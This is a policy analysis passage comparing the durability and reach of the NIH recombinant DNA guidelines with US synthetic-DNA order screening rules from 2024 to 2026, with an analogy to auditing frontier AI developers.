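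Patents gave NIH another way to influence companies. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had invented the basic technique with federal money. Stanford asked NIH to review its policy on patenting such inventions, which led to NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). NIH let universities keep licensing these inventions, provided the companies using them met the guidelines' containment standards. Dozens of companies bought Stanford's licence in 1981. NIH could thus set terms even for companies it had no other hold over, because they could hardly do without the technique.

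Companies also had reason to fear a law that would be worse for them than the guidelines. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* describes an administration bill that would have made researchers register every project before starting it, whether the money was public or private. Congress was too divided to pass any of the twelve bills, but companies could not have known that in 1977. Following the guidelines helped them argue that a law was unnecessary.

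Some local governments did pass laws. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, held contentious hearings and set up a committee to visit laboratories and review proposed experiments. In 1977 the city made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA research there, including research by companies. A company could avoid the law by moving to another town, but would then be further from the scientists it wanted to hire.

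Liability probably mattered as well. If a microbe had escaped and made people ill, a company that had ignored the standard every university followed would have struggled to persuade a court that it had been careful.

The National Library of Medicine goes further, saying that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies used their regulatory powers to compel the few private laboratories to comply with the NIH guidelines. The FDA could put pressure on a company that would one day need its approval for a product, but no federal law imposed the guidelines on companies in general. If one had, NIH would not have needed a voluntary procedure.

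These pressures all operated at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Only the links through universities and patents came from NIH's funding. The others came from legislators, courts and drug regulators, so the companies' behaviour is weaker evidence of funders' power than it first appears.

### Did the guidelines succeed?

The case for the guidelines is that NIH got a whole field to accept common safety rules within about sixteen months of Asilomar, without stopping the research. By 1979, no *E. coli* experiment under the rules had caused harm, and NIH relaxed the rules for them that year. Congress might have taken much longer to relax a law. In the three decades after 1976, no recombinant DNA experiment accidentally produced a new epidemic disease.

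The obvious objection is that the hazard proved far smaller than people had feared. If the experiments were nearly harmless, laboratories that ignored every rule would not have caused epidemics either. The absence of epidemics therefore shows only that the guidelines were not disastrously weak, not that they prevented an epidemic.

The low hazard also made compliance cheap. As NIH relaxed its requirements, c in the earlier inequality fell, and companies had less and less to gain by leaving the voluntary scheme. Nobody knows whether they would have stayed if there had been an accident in 1978 and NIH had responded by requiring the most expensive laboratories for everyone. Frontier AI developers may face that situation, because the precautions they need could become more expensive as their models become more capable.

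### Voluntary screening of DNA orders

Companies now make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a text file and receives the DNA by post. Before making it, a careful supplier screens the order, checking whether the sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a small piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London. That December a US federal advisory board recommended that researchers with federal money buy only from suppliers that screened orders. The government did not adopt this recommendation until 2024 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

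In the meantime the industry mostly regulated itself. Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure, and the government issued voluntary guidance the next year. A 2015 review found that most suppliers followed the guidance. But the price of DNA kept falling while the experts who examined suspicious orders remained expensive, so screening took a growing share of each sale and suppliers had more to gain by skipping it.

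Later tests were less reassuring. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested were willing to supply DNA that the researchers thought should have raised concern. Twelve of those companies belonged to the consortium. The consortium replied that its members had screened the orders correctly and knew that they came from well-known laboratories at MIT. This is a reasonable defence, but it also suggests that companies give considerable weight to a customer's reputation. Another study that year, based on interviews with 18 companies, found that their practices varied and attributed this to a lack of standard oversight.

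Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has set a 2030 goal for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). The funder evidently thinks the industry is still some way short of that.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

In April 2024, the White House announced OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order also covered cloud companies. Under the framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework.

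The government had no agreed way of checking these declarations. Biden's order had required two federal agencies to develop standards and tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. DNA suppliers had the same incentive to overstate how careful they were as defence contractors had when they vouched for their own cybersecurity.

The framework's first requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took eighteen months.

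During the delay, even specialists disagreed about which rules applied, which gave suppliers good reason to wait before paying for better screening. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Trump's order had rescinded the framework, and reported confusion among academic researchers. The health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace it. As late as October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) told suppliers that the framework's stricter second stage would begin on October 13 and that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

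### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued a considerably stricter replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also test the suppliers by trying to get past their controls. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

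Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One person's violation can count against the whole institution, as it could under the NIH guidelines. The policy also makes compliance a factor in federal payment decisions, so the law against defrauding the government can apply.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts were fairly positive about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Esvelt welcomed the rules but pointed out that they cover only researchers with federal funding, and hoped that suppliers would screen everyone else too. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules do not apply outside the United States or cover DNA-making machines already in use.

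NIST's budget is the most serious practical weakness. The policy gives the agency a lot of work in a short time but makes its duties depend on available funding. If NIST can't afford to test suppliers, their certificates may be worth little more than the declarations they replaced.

### How a purchase condition reaches suppliers

The policy pressures suppliers by threatening their sales. Suppose a supplier sells $50 million of DNA a year and makes a 10% profit. If federally funded laboratories account for 60% of its sales, it would lose $3 million in profit by refusing to screen, so it will accept screening that costs $1 million. If they account for only 10%, it would lose $500,000 and would do better to refuse. In the earlier inequality, V − O is the profit from customers who need the government's money.

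That profit is large for many suppliers. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Foreign suppliers that want to sell to American laboratories with federal grants have to meet the same conditions. Mehta and Hopkins think that if American rules also covered private buyers, they could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

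The funding condition is weakest against suppliers that sell only to private customers. They have nothing to lose by ignoring it, and someone planning an attack would look for such a supplier. According to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI points out that even a certified supplier may choose not to screen its private customers' orders.

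Suppliers that screen DNA orders pay for a precaution their competitors can skip. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), the head of a DNA company warns that a supplier that doesn't screen may win the order, and asks Congress to make screening compulsory. He has a commercial interest, because a law would impose the same costs on his rivals. Mehta and Hopkins add that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and could use regulation to protect their position. The company head's argument is still correct, and careful AI auditors make the same argument about careless ones.

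In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also called for a law requiring suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders and keep records, in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Screening would help stop someone who had used an AI model to design a dangerous organism from obtaining its DNA. The law would place little burden on the AI companies, since suppliers would do the screening, but their heads notably did not think voluntary commitments were enough for another industry.

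Two bills would do what the letter asks. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced the first in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. House members introduced the second on 31 August, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them.

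The European Union may be the first to make screening mandatory. It is considering a law that would apply to all suppliers in its market and fine violators up to 5% of their worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

### Why the NIH guidelines lasted longer

The NIH guidelines have remained in force under every president since 1976, whereas Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework nine days after it was due to take effect. Both were conditions on federal funding without a statute of their own, so their legal form does not explain the difference.

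The NIH guidelines have proved more durable than the DNA screening framework, and one likely reason is who issued them. NIH wrote its guidelines with a committee of scientists, many of whom had asked for rules, and revised them through its own procedures. The framework grew out of Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had promised to revoke. Trump's administration also wanted DNA suppliers to screen, but the rules still disappeared for eighteen months. The new policy is also a presidential document, so a later president can change it.

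Universities also had time to build the NIH guidelines into their routines. An institution that has a biosafety committee with staff, forms and regular meetings would probably keep reviewing experiments through a few months of confusion in Washington. The 2024 framework had no such organisation to support it. If NIST gets enough money to certify suppliers for several years, the purchase rules may become just as hard to abandon.

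A government could easily apply similar rules to the AI researchers it funds, including start-ups that train models on public supercomputers. Frontier developers mostly do not need its grants, so it would have to reach them through their customers. It could, for example, require federally funded researchers to buy AI services only from developers that had passed an independent audit. But those researchers buy a large share of the country's synthetic DNA and probably only a small share of its AI services. A developer earning billions of dollars a month from businesses and the public could afford to lose their business.
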